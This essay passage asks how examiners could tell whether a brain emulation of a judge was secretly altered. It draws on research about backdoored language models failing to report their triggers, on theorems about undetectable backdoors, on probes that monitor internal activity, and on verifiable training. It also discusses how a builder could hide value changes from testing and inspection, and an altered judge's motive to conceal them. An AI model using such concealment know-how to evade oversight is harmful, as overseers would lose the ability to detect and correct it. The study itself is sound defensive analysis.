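Examiners might ask the emulated judge whether her values have changed, since she has a view of her own mind that they lack. Evidence from human introspection gives limited support for relying on her answer. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph, or sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

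The effect, known as choice blindness, extends to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed some statements people had just rated in a survey, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said.

People seem to know something about their own if-then rules. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of conscientiousness in 63 college students. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for the rest. These students had lived through the situations many times, but the judge has never held unchecked power, so she has no experience of this rule in herself.

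Her confidence would probably come from the original. She accurately remembers the original's thirty years of restraint, and those memories would support the same sincere promise to respect the law whether or not the builder had altered her.

### Asking language models about their triggers

Researchers can test introspection more directly in machines, because they know what they planted. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked two backdoored models to name their own triggers and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Both models scored 0. After extra training on reversed examples, which run from the bad behaviour back to the trigger, they still scored only 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses.

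Models can learn to report the behaviour much more easily than the condition. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of models that each brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, when a message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the models describe themselves. On 100 new models, the adapter's answers about the topic scored about 4.8 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, compared with about 1.2 when the models were simply asked without the adapter. Another adapter, trained to name the code, got none of the 100 right. The result was the same for each of five base models.

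Goel and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call partly speculative. A model can name the behaviour just by producing a version of it, but to name the trigger it may have to run its trigger detector backwards, which can be as hard as reversing a one-way function. If so, a judge whose trigger was a digital signature could not work it out by introspection, just as her examiners could not work it out from outside.

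In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on a much wider range of planted behaviours. Without an adapter, models described their own behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With an adapter, an AI auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its investigations of the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to confess. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that obeyed harmful requests only when written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of these models reported at least once that they obeyed harmful requests, but none of the nine ever mentioned the cipher.

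One of their experiments is closer to the judge's case, because an emulation altered during construction would never have had an unaltered state to compare itself with. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter could expose two planted behaviours, one of them the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, when the adapter was trained on a model that already had them. The models had never reported either behaviour under direct questioning. With the adapter, 8% and 10% of answers described the behaviours correctly, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training.

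The main weakness is that models confidently report behaviours they don't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an adapter from Shenoy's team on seven models with planted behaviours and one without. With the adapter, models confidently described a wrong behaviour in 59% of all answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method reduced this to 29%, and raised the share of questions with at least one correct description in five attempts from 39% to 66%. A description counted as correct if it named the behaviour, even if it didn't name the trigger. Their method also needs the data that produced the behaviour, which a dishonest builder would be unlikely to hand over.

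Accidental faults may be easier to report. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available models and measured how further training had changed their responses to harmful requests, often as a side effect. They trained adapters to report these changes, and the adapters also worked on models and kinds of harm that were not in their training data. The best adapter worked by separating the base model's activity from what further training had added. Doing the same for the judge would require a trusted, unaltered version of her.

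The most encouraging result on triggers comes from Shen and colleagues. They had a backdoored model propose possible triggers, tried each one on the model, and rewarded proposals that made it misbehave. One model that dropped its safety rules when given the word "SUDO" suddenly began to name that word. But the trainers had to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The method also works only if some guess eventually succeeds, so it would presumably fail against a long random trigger.

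### What a sincere denial is worth

Models' ordinary statements about themselves may not come from self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing each model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seemed to be applying a general theory of AI assistants. The judge might likewise answer from a theory of what careful judges do, or from the original's opinion of herself.

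Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard for introspection. A report must be accurate and must also depend on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did. Lindsey tested this by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

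A model can also deny a change that it has information about. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had inserted a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its internal activity showed clear signs of detection. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any increase in false alarms. In both this experiment and Lindsey's, however, the concept had been active inside the model, either earlier or, in Lindsey's, while the model was answering. A dormant alteration may never have affected the judge's thoughts, which would leave her nothing to notice.

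An active alteration might not feel foreign to her either. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. If the judge's builder changed what she wanted as well as what she did, she might find her new conduct reasonable and attribute it to experience.

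Builders can also shape what a mind reports about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's statements about its inner life are poor evidence if its makers trained it to produce them. Training can also promote honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes adding a separate honest persona to a model, switched on only to review what the model has done. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that it detected the problem 96% of the time on a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had used in their auditing game. That is impressive, but the persona reviews only past behaviour, and in most sessions the altered judge would have done nothing for it to report.

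Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much her denial counts as evidence. If the alteration is dormant and she has no access to it, she is equally likely to deny it whether or not it exists, so her denial doesn't change the odds. Suppose instead that an altered judge would report the alteration 10% of the time, about the highest rate Shenoy and colleagues found without an adapter, and that a faithful one would never report an alteration. A denial then lowers a 1% probability of alteration to about 0.9%.

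A confession might not be much stronger evidence. In one of Shenoy's tests, an adapter made models claim to be hiding an ability in 33% of answers when they were hiding one, and in 15.8% when they had a different fault. If the same rates applied to the judge, a confession would raise the probability from 1% to about 2%.

Once the trigger holds, she may have more to report, but she also has a reason to keep quiet, since she could lose the power she now wants to keep if she answers honestly. Questioning a copy that has never been exposed to the trigger would probably be more useful. The examiners could show that copy recordings of how she behaved under the trigger, without saying whose behaviour it was, and ask whether the original would have behaved that way. The copy knows the original better than anyone else, so this is perhaps the nearest the examiners can get to the missing answer.

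She may still judge herself too favourably. Where a high rate was harmful, Blandfort and Pawar's models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general, and their general estimates predicted their own conduct at least as well as their self-estimates did. The examiners might therefore do better to ask her what a judge very like her would have done.

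## Would inspecting the emulation's structure settle the matter?

If the judge can't tell her examiners whether she has been altered, they can inspect the data and program that make up her emulation. According to the seventh step of the argument, examiners who have both could read every number in them and still not find the alteration.

### What there is to inspect

Examiners with full access can inspect five things: the scan, the wiring that software reconstructed from it, the models of neurons and synapses with their parameters, the simulator that runs those models and links them to a body, and the activity of the running emulation. A builder could tamper with any of the first four, and the effects might show in the fifth.

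| Part | What examiners can compare it with | What tampering might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | The brain tissue, if anyone kept it | Edited images |
| Wiring | The scan | Added, missing or redirected connections |
| Neuron and synapse models | Measurements of living tissue | Slightly wrong strengths, chemistry or learning rules |
| Simulator | Another simulator running the same small network | Code that waits for a date, a phrase or a situation |
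| Running activity | Recordings of the living brain | Unusual firing while the trigger holds |

A human brain has too many synapses for people to inspect one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has 86 billion neurons and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. Checking 100 trillion synapses at one per second would take a person over 3 million years, so people would have to check samples or leave the work to software. Samples can easily miss small changes. If the builder altered a million synapses out of 100 trillion, examiners would have to draw about 300 million at random for a 95% chance of including at least one altered synapse. Software could check that many, but it would also have to recognise an altered synapse.

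The emulation is much easier to observe and manipulate than a brain. A simulator can log every simulated neuron continuously, whereas as of September 2025 nobody had recorded every spike from 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Examiners can also set a simulated hormone to any level to test some internal triggers, such as extreme stress, without waiting for them to occur naturally.

### Comparing the emulation with the brain

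Training produces a language model's weights, and a second run with different random numbers would produce different ones, so no weight has a correct value. An auditor who finds an odd circuit therefore has to work out what it does before she can call it suspicious.

Examiners of an emulation can object much sooner, because any given synapse either was in the original judge's brain or wasn't. If the builder added neurons to check for a secret signature, those neurons would have no counterpart in the scan, and the examiners could reject them without knowing what they did. But the standard would have to be strict. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, which is sensible for research but would let a human emulation omit 8.6 billion neurons.

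The comparison works only for the emulation's starting state, because the judge's synapses change, as they should, once she begins to learn. Examiners would have to check the file saved before her first session and, separately, the rules by which her synapses change.

All this assumes that the scan images have not been altered. An AI that builds the emulation might also process the images, and it could edit them to match the wiring it wanted. Ordinary processing would help hide the edits, because software routinely aligns the images, removes artefacts and reduces noise before tracing begins. Keeping all the raw images for comparison would be expensive. At a resolution of 10 nanometres they would fill at least 2 zettabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. AI-based compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold,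 but examiners would then see only what the compression program kept.

The tissue is a better reference. Scanning destroys the brain but needn't destroy the sections cut from it. In one method, a knife inside the microscope shaves off and discards each section, and the microscope images the surface underneath. In another, called array tomography, technicians collect the sections on a wafer or tape and can image them again later. Examiners who insisted on the second method could choose spots at random, image them on their own microscope and compare the results with the builder's scan. Checking 3,000 spots would give them a 95% chance of catching a forgery that affected one spot in a thousand. They could still miss a forgery confined to a few small places, and they would have to arrange for the sections to be kept before anyone cut the brain.

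### What an honest scan leaves open

Even if the images are unaltered, software makes mistakes when it traces neurons. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two separate neurons. A connection that the builder planted could be mistaken for a merge error. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. People had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

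AI is making proofreading much faster. One system, PATHFINDER, reportedly raised throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. But the brain is so large that even excellent tracing leaves many errors. If software got one synapse in a million wrong, 100 trillion synapses would contain 100 million errors, and a million planted ones would add only 1% to the total. The examiners' best hope of finding the planted errors would be that these have to be where they serve a purpose, whereas accidental errors occur all over the brain.

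A builder could hide an alteration more easily in the unmeasured parameters than in the tracing errors. Recordings of the living brain are supposed to supply what the scan omits, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings, which only observe the brain, often fail to determine a model's parameters because different settings can produce much the same output.

Suppose a synapse's effect equals the amount of transmitter it releases multiplied by the sensitivity of the receiving cell, and recordings show an effect of 6. The release could be 2 and the sensitivity 3, or the release could be 1 and the sensitivity 6. If severe stress raises the release by 1, the effect becomes 9 in the first case and 12 in the second. A builder could choose the wrong pair without contradicting the scan or any recording made while the judge was calm, and the two versions of her would differ only under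 stress.

Experimenters can often tell such cases apart by stimulating chosen neurons and observing the effects. In mice they do this with light, after making the neurons sensitive to it. Zanichelli and colleagues consider optical methods unusable in people for now, which leaves electrodes. During brain surgery, one team recorded at most about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Once the scan has destroyed the judge's brain, nobody can take further measurements from it.

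The examiners could still narrow the builder's choices. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who found in mouse cortex that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so examiners could estimate each strength from the images and question any value far from its estimate. Newer methods that swell the tissue before imaging can also label chosen proteins, which would reveal some of the chemistry.

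The examiners could also limit how many numbers the builder can choose. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system using one set of properties for each type of neuron and one strength per synapse for each pair of types. With 1,000 types, a builder following that rule would set at most a million such strengths instead of 100 trillion, and could hardly alter one circuit without altering every other circuit made of the same types. Even the model of the whole fly brain that used a single constant for all its connections got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But some of what makes the judge who she is may lie in the differences that such a rule averages away, so the emulation might be easier to check but less like her.

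### Checking the parts instead of the whole

Yudkowsky's proposal to test only neurons, synapses and perhaps a pair of cortical columns depends on the inference that a whole brain made of faithful parts is also faithful. The proposal is attractive because the AI would need a good model only of how neurons work, not of which features of a person matter. He points out that any description of what the brain is *for* already involves values. One could equally say that the brain computes whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even, but nobody would want an upload to preserve that.

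Checking parts requires a tolerance, since no simulated neuron will match a real one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting deviations smaller than the brain's noise floor, the amount its activity varies when the same trial is repeated. Yudkowsky's objection to his own proposal also applies to this standard. Adding one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration, to a neuron disturbs it less than heat alone does. But disturbances that small could still have a very significant total effect if they all pushed some larger function of the brain in the same direction.

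A single artificial neuron is enough to show the effect. Suppose it receives 10,000 inputs, each contributing 1 unit on average and varying at random by about 0.1. The total then averages 10,000 units and has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10 units. If the neuron fires only when the total exceeds 10,050, five standard deviations above the average, it fires about 3 times in 10 million.

Suppose each input now has an error of 0.01, a tenth of its noise. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel. The total error is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 unit, and the neuron still almost never fires. If they all point upwards, they add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 units, which raises the average total to 10,100. The neuron then fails to fire only about 3 times in 10 million. An examiner who checked the inputs one by one against the noise floor would pass them all.

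Biases can also accumulate. If a faulty learning rule strengthened a synapse by one part in a billion every second, and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be about 88% stronger after twenty years. Random errors of the same size would change it by only about 0.003%.

Real neurons are harder to tip than this. Their inputs are not all active together, the noise in different inputs is often correlated, and brains correct their own drift in ways a good emulation would copy. Still, when the errors all push in the same direction and the noise is independent across inputs, the total error grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the total noise grows only with its square root.

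That arithmetic helps the examiners too. Suppose they can estimate each synapse's true strength from the scan with a random error of 10%. Averaged over 10,000 synapses, the error falls to about 0.1%, so a uniform bias of 1% would be obvious. They would probably catch Yudkowsky's serotonin skew this way, unless their own estimates had a similar bias.

A careful builder would strengthen some synapses and weaken others, according to the decision each one favours, so that the average stayed the same. The examiners would then have to sort the synapses into the right groups before averaging, and there are about 10^3010 ways to divide 10,000 synapses in two. Instead of trying them all, examiners who suspected that the trigger was unchecked power could find the neurons that become active when the judge believes nobody can overrule her, and average over those neurons' synapses. Guessing the trigger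 therefore helps with inspection, as it does with testing.

Testing larger pieces of brain would also help, because an aligned bias stands out more from the noise as the piece grows. But larger pieces are also closer to being someone, which is the ethical problem that led Yudkowsky to prefer small ones.

### Theorems about reading every parameter

The obstacles so far have been practical ones, with too much to read and too few measurements. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some artificial networks, reading everything is not enough to detect a hidden alteration.

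Goldwasser and colleagues designed a signature backdoor that can be added to any model, but they did not try to hide it from someone who reads the network. Such a reader still couldn't feasibly produce an input that triggers it. Examiners of an emulation wouldn't need one, because if they found the signature check, they could force it to report a valid signature and watch what the judge did next.

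Their other theorem does apply to someone who can read the network's weights. It covers networks with a single hidden layer, trained by the random features method, in which the maker fills the hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. A dishonest maker follows the prescribed training exactly, on the prescribed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Whoever holds the secret key can then change the network's classification of any input by altering that input slightly. No feasible computation can distinguish this network from one made honestly, even given every weight and all the training data.

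Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two versions. One assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the other that a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard to detect. The first version relies on arbitrary lattices, whereas Anthropic's November attack concerned structured ones.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a weakness in the lattice version, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. The tampering is hidden, but the key gives its holder no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better.

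Their own theorem covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input from n numbers to a much smaller number, m. In the later layers, small changes in the input must not produce very large changes in the output, and large changes must not produce very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

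The hiding is then stronger than in the 2022 theorem, because it holds however much computing power the examiner has. No test can beat chance by more than about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) to 100 (m), that is about one percentage point.

For any input, the maker can produce a different input to which the network gives almost the same output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody else can feasibly find even one pair of inputs with outputs that close. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network placed it much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another boot. If something similar were possible in the judge, the builder could perhaps write a false case file that looked to her like a genuine one, but this wouldn't change what she cares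 about.

Neither theorem covers brains. Both describe networks that pass signals in one direction, with no memory and no further learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden-layer backdoors would survive more training. An emulated brain has many feedback loops, and it changes every day. The theorems also define "undetectable" by comparison with the output of a specified honest procedure, and nobody has yet written such a procedure for building an emulated person.

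The biggest difference between the proofs and the emulation case is the role of random numbers. In both proofs, the tampering is in a layer that an honest maker would also have filled at random, so no particular value in it can be wrong. Most of an emulation's wiring has to match a brain. The resemblance is closest for parameters that the scan didn't measure. If an honest builder would draw a million of these from a statistical distribution, a dishonest one could choose them to look like random draws, and examiners might be unable to tell. This is an argument by analogy, not a proven result, and it would be much weaker if the examiners supplied the random numbers themselves.

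Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 extension of the earlier work to language models. It relies on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The method is far from practical, and even the honest models have to contain scrambled circuits. An honest emulation would not need a scrambled circuit, so examiners could refuse any emulation that contained one.

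For the seventh step, then, the theorems refute the general claim that anyone who can read every parameter can find any alteration, but they don't show that a builder could hide a change of values in a person.

### Watching her from inside

Examiners who can't find an alteration beforehand might monitor the judge's internal activity once she takes office. Probes of internal activity have done well on AI models with planted triggers. Srivastava calculates how many observations such monitoring needs, assuming the examiners already have a probe that detects whether the trigger condition is met.

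Let the probe's quality γ be the share of triggered cases it recognises, plus the share of ordinary cases it correctly passes, minus 1. A perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. To estimate the average harm she does in office to within r, with a probability of at most η of being further off, it is enough to have

m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from use and the same number from testing. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case, so γ is 0.8, and the examiners want her rate of bad decisions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. They need about 61,700 samples of each kind. If she decides 1,000 cases a year, that means more than sixty years in office.

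The bound is too optimistic for the judge. Its formula doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing, so probes seem to avoid the limits on black-box tests. But Srivastava's proof uses the test samples to learn how badly the system behaves when the trigger holds. With a trigger rate of one in a million, 61,700 test sessions have only about a 6% chance of containing the trigger. The examiners could instead score her actual rulings in office, but then they wouldn't need the probe. By the standard inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 scored rulings would give the same accuracy.

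The existence of a working probe is also a large assumption. The examiners must know how accurate it is, which normally means having tried it on cases where the trigger was present. They have no such cases unless they know the trigger, and if they know it, they can stage it and watch what she does without the probe. Even a correct estimate of her average harm wouldn't rule out a second trigger that hasn't come up yet.

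### Which alterations inspection would catch

The easiest alteration to find would be separate machinery, such as code that waits for a date, code outside the brain that rewrites her values when no court can overrule her, or neurons that aren't in the scan. A trigger that depends on a digital signature almost certainly needs such machinery, because checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, and no brain has circuits for that. A trigger that depends on a secret phrase would be harder to find, because people already recognise phrases, and a planted one might pass for a memory.

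Inspection would also have a good chance of detecting crude changes to the brain itself, such as a uniform skew in its chemistry or extensive rewiring, if somebody kept the tissue. It is least likely to detect small, coordinated adjustments that the builder makes to parameters nobody measured, in circuits the original judge also used to think about power. These adjustments add no foreign structure, and each is within the range an honest builder might have chosen.

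Testing has almost the opposite strengths. Examiners can't guess a signature in a test, but they can find the machinery that checks it by inspecting the structure. Inspection may never reveal a slight bias in the circuits that represent unchecked power, whereas examiners can think of that situation and try to stage it. To evade both testing and inspection, a builder would need a situation that the examiners don't think of, and would have to make the change through small adjustments alone. The seventh step may well be true of such an alteration, but it is too strong as a claim about every alteration. It is unknown whether small adjustments could reverse a judge's values without disturbing her ordinary work.

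Inspection could also give the testers a list of every parameter that neither the scan nor the recordings fixed. They could make copies of the judge with those parameters set to other values that fit the evidence equally well, and put all the copies in the same staged position of power. If the copies behaved alike, the builder's choices would probably matter little there. If some kept to the law and others didn't, the testers would know that the judge's conduct in that position came at least partly from the builder's choices, whether or not the builder meant any harm.

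## Can checks on how the emulation was built replace inspection of the result?

The parameters that nobody measured are hard to inspect because an honest builder could have set them in many ways. The examiners could remove that freedom by agreeing beforehand how to set every parameter. Let s be the judge's scan and recordings, r a list of random numbers, and P a published procedure that turns them into an emulation. The builder should then deliver exactly

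e = P(s, r).

If the builder changes even one synapse, its file will differ from the correct one, and a computer can find the difference by comparing the two files bit by bit. The examiners don't have to understand the judge's mind or guess the trigger. The theorems about hiding a change from someone who reads every parameter don't prevent this check from working, as long as the builder doesn't choose r, because the examiners would know what every parameter should be.

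They still need a way to find out what P(s, r) is without trusting the builder.

### Running the build again

The simplest way is to run P again on someone else's computers. This usually fails with large AI models because computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can affect the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, so two untampered runs of the same recipe end with slightly different parameters. A near match wouldn't be enough in the judge's case, because tiny errors that all push in the same direction can change what she does.

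In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained for about a month on 48 graphics chips, in a way that others could reproduce exactly. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training text and the rounding rules for each kind of chip. They also computed each random number from a seed and a position, so these numbers are the same however many chips share the work. An auditor can replay any training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if any bit of the data did.

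At the reported speed, the run took about 85,000 steps. A dishonest trainer could put in any parameters it liked by falsifying only one step, ideally the last. If 1,000 auditors each replayed one step at random, they would have about a 1% chance of checking the false one. They would need about 255,000 random checks for a 95% chance, but 85,000 auditors who divided the steps among themselves would be certain to check it.

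Schemes that need less computation check only a sample. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to its intermediate results before it learns which intervals the auditors will replay. This deters a trainer who wants to save money by skipping work, because saving much would require skipping many intervals. But a builder may have only a single change to hide, and if the auditors replay 5% of the intervals, they miss a change made within one interval 95% of the time.

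Several builders can also each do the whole job and compare results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee with little computing power can settle their disputes. Suppose two builders run a million steps and end with different results. Each sends the referee hashes of its state at 100 evenly spaced points, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge. They repeat this within that interval and find the exact step after three rounds. They then compare the operations inside that step to find the first one whose results differ, and the referee recomputes only that operation. The referee accepts the right result as long as at least one builder is honest, but accepts a wrong one if they are all dishonest.

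Rerunning a human build would be much harder. Sending the 2 zettabytes of raw images over a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would take more than 600 years, so auditors would have to fetch only the pieces they had agreed to check. But if honest auditors together check every step, they rule out any departure from P, whatever its trigger.

The builder might also swap the file after the examiners have approved it. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), others can reproduce a language model's outputs exactly on most current hardware if its operator records the type of chip, the exact parameters and the way the chips share the work. If the judge's operators kept similar records, along with a recording of everything she saw and heard, examiners could replay a random afternoon in court and confirm that the approved emulation had produced what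 she said and did. The replay would also make a copy of her live through that afternoon again.

### Proving the computation

Auditors who rerun the build need the scan, and anyone with the scan and P can make a copy of the judge. She might reasonably refuse to give thousands of strangers that ability. A zero-knowledge proof would let auditors check the builder's work without seeing her scan.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work for neural networks. The builder publishes a commitment to the data, a short fingerprint that prevents the builder from changing the data later. It then writes the computation as equations in whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, as hours wrap around at 12. Most of the equations state that a long list of products adds up to some value v. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the builder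 proves that each input appears with its output in a table agreed in advance.

The examiner checks the sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose a sum has 2^n terms, which are the values of a polynomial f when each of its n variables is 0 or 1. The builder sends a polynomial g(X), which it says is the sum of f over every variable except the first. The examiner checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum v, picks a random number t, and asks the builder to show that the sum with the first variable set to t equals g(t). This new sum has half as many terms. After n rounds only one value of f is left, and the examiner checks it against the commitment.

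If v is false, the builder must send a false g to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false claim goes undetected in a round with probability at most d/p. For a trillion terms, n is about 40. If d is 2 and p is near 2^64, the probability that a false total passes every round is at most about 4 in 10^18. Systems used in practice also hide the values the builder sends, so the examiner learns nothing about the data.

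These proofs still take a lot of computing time to produce. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues cite proof times of two to four minutes for one step of fine-tuning in which only a small adapter changes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In 2025, Arun and colleagues had put the overhead of such proofs at 10,000 times or more. If the judge's build took a month, a proof that took 1,000 times as long would take 83 years on the same machines. Checking a proof is faster than producing one, but in one of the systems that Xia and colleagues measured, checking still took 14% to 31% as long.

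The time needed is falling fastest for proofs that a finished model ran correctly. *Sable* (2026) reports about 23 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of one) that a language model processes. An older system that Xia and colleagues list took about 390 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, although results from different systems aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Computing needed, compared with an ordinary run | Who must be honest | Who sees the scan |
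|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of every step, as in Donaghy and colleagues | About 5 times, plus the replays | At least one auditor for each step | The auditors |
| Several builders and a referee, as in Arun and colleagues | Between 2 and 10 times | At least one builder | Every builder |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step, in Xia and colleagues | About 1,000 times | Nobody, if the cryptography holds | Only the builder |
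| Tamper-resistant chips, in Xia and colleagues | Little extra | The chip's maker | The builder |

A proof rules out the same departures from P as a complete rerun does. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists some of these departures for AI models, including training on data outside the agreed set, skipping or reordering updates, and changing the settings. But a builder that could break the cryptography could forge a proof. After the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, the judge's examiners might prefer proofs based on hashes to ones based on elliptic curves, an older kind of public-key mathematics. Xia and colleagues found no publicly available hash-based program that could handle a large language model from end to end.

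Brain models use real numbers, and most of these systems prove only that a rounded version of the computation is correct. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for proving that a result is close to the exact answer. An honest builder whose error is at most Δ₀ always passes, and a builder whose error exceeds a larger limit Δ almost always fails. This isn't strict enough for the judge's parameters, though it seems natural for a simulation. If every parameter could be off by a small Δ, a dishonest builder could choose the errors so that they added up. It would be safer to fix one rounding rule, even an arbitrary one, and require an exact match.

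A weaker kind of proof is easier to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how to prove that a model reaches a stated score on public data without proving how it was trained. A builder could similarly prove that the judge's emulation predicts her brain recordings to within, say, 2%. But this is still a test of the finished emulation, and an altered one could do just as well if the trigger never occurred while she was being recorded.

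### Random numbers from outside

The build procedure may require the builder to draw the unmeasured parameters at random from a stated distribution. If the builder also supplies the random numbers, it can choose ones that suit it. Auditors who rerun the procedure with the same numbers will still get an identical file, and a proof of the computation will still be valid.

Goldwasser and colleagues designed their hidden-layer backdoor to work in this way, so a customer could receive a sound proof of correct training along with a backdoored model. To prevent this, they suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the maker prove it drew them properly, or that a group of servers produce them jointly.

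For the third remedy, each server picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. When all the commitments are in, the servers reveal their numbers and add them, wrapping around at a fixed limit. If at least one server picked at random and kept its number secret until the reveal, the total is random, whatever the others did. Without commitments, the last server could see the other numbers and choose its own to set the total. Even with commitments, the last server could block an unfavorable total by refusing to reveal its number, so the rules must prevent a refusal from forcing a new draw.

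The judge's examiners should draw r only after P and s are final, since a builder that already knew r could adjust the procedure to suit it. They should also draw only once, because a builder that could secretly restart the build a million times could choose whichever of the million judges suited it best. With the kind of generator that Gensyn used, a short seed determines every later draw, so outsiders need to supply only the seed. The builder then can't influence the draws, but it might still have influenced the distribution they come from, which is part of P.

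### A compiler that hides its own changes

Auditors who rerun P also have to trust the software that runs it. The programmer Ken Thompson explained why this is difficult in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs.

Thompson changed the Unix compiler so that it added a secret way in for him whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he made a second one that caused the compiler to put both changes back whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and the altered compiler would still produce altered compilers from the clean source. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) recounts that Thompson tried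 this on another group at Bell Labs, who never discovered it. Thompson had also altered the tool they could have used to read the machine code.

The judge's builder could do the same. The published text of P might be flawless, but the compiler that prepares it for the machine could add a few lines whenever it detects a brain simulator. Every auditor who used that compiler would get the same altered judge, and their perfect agreement would look like strong evidence that she was faithful. Gensyn's auditors could have a similar problem, because they all depend on its library of reproducible arithmetic, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary.

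Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. In the simplest case, A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source code, and T is the independent compiler.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code will look nothing like A's, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S specifies.

2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.

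3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If S is the true source of A, then A and B behave identically, and C should match A exactly. If A contains a hidden change, C won't match, because A played no part in making C. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that T can be slow or even malicious, provided it doesn't affect this particular compilation. He formally proves that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the large, widely used GCC. But a match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

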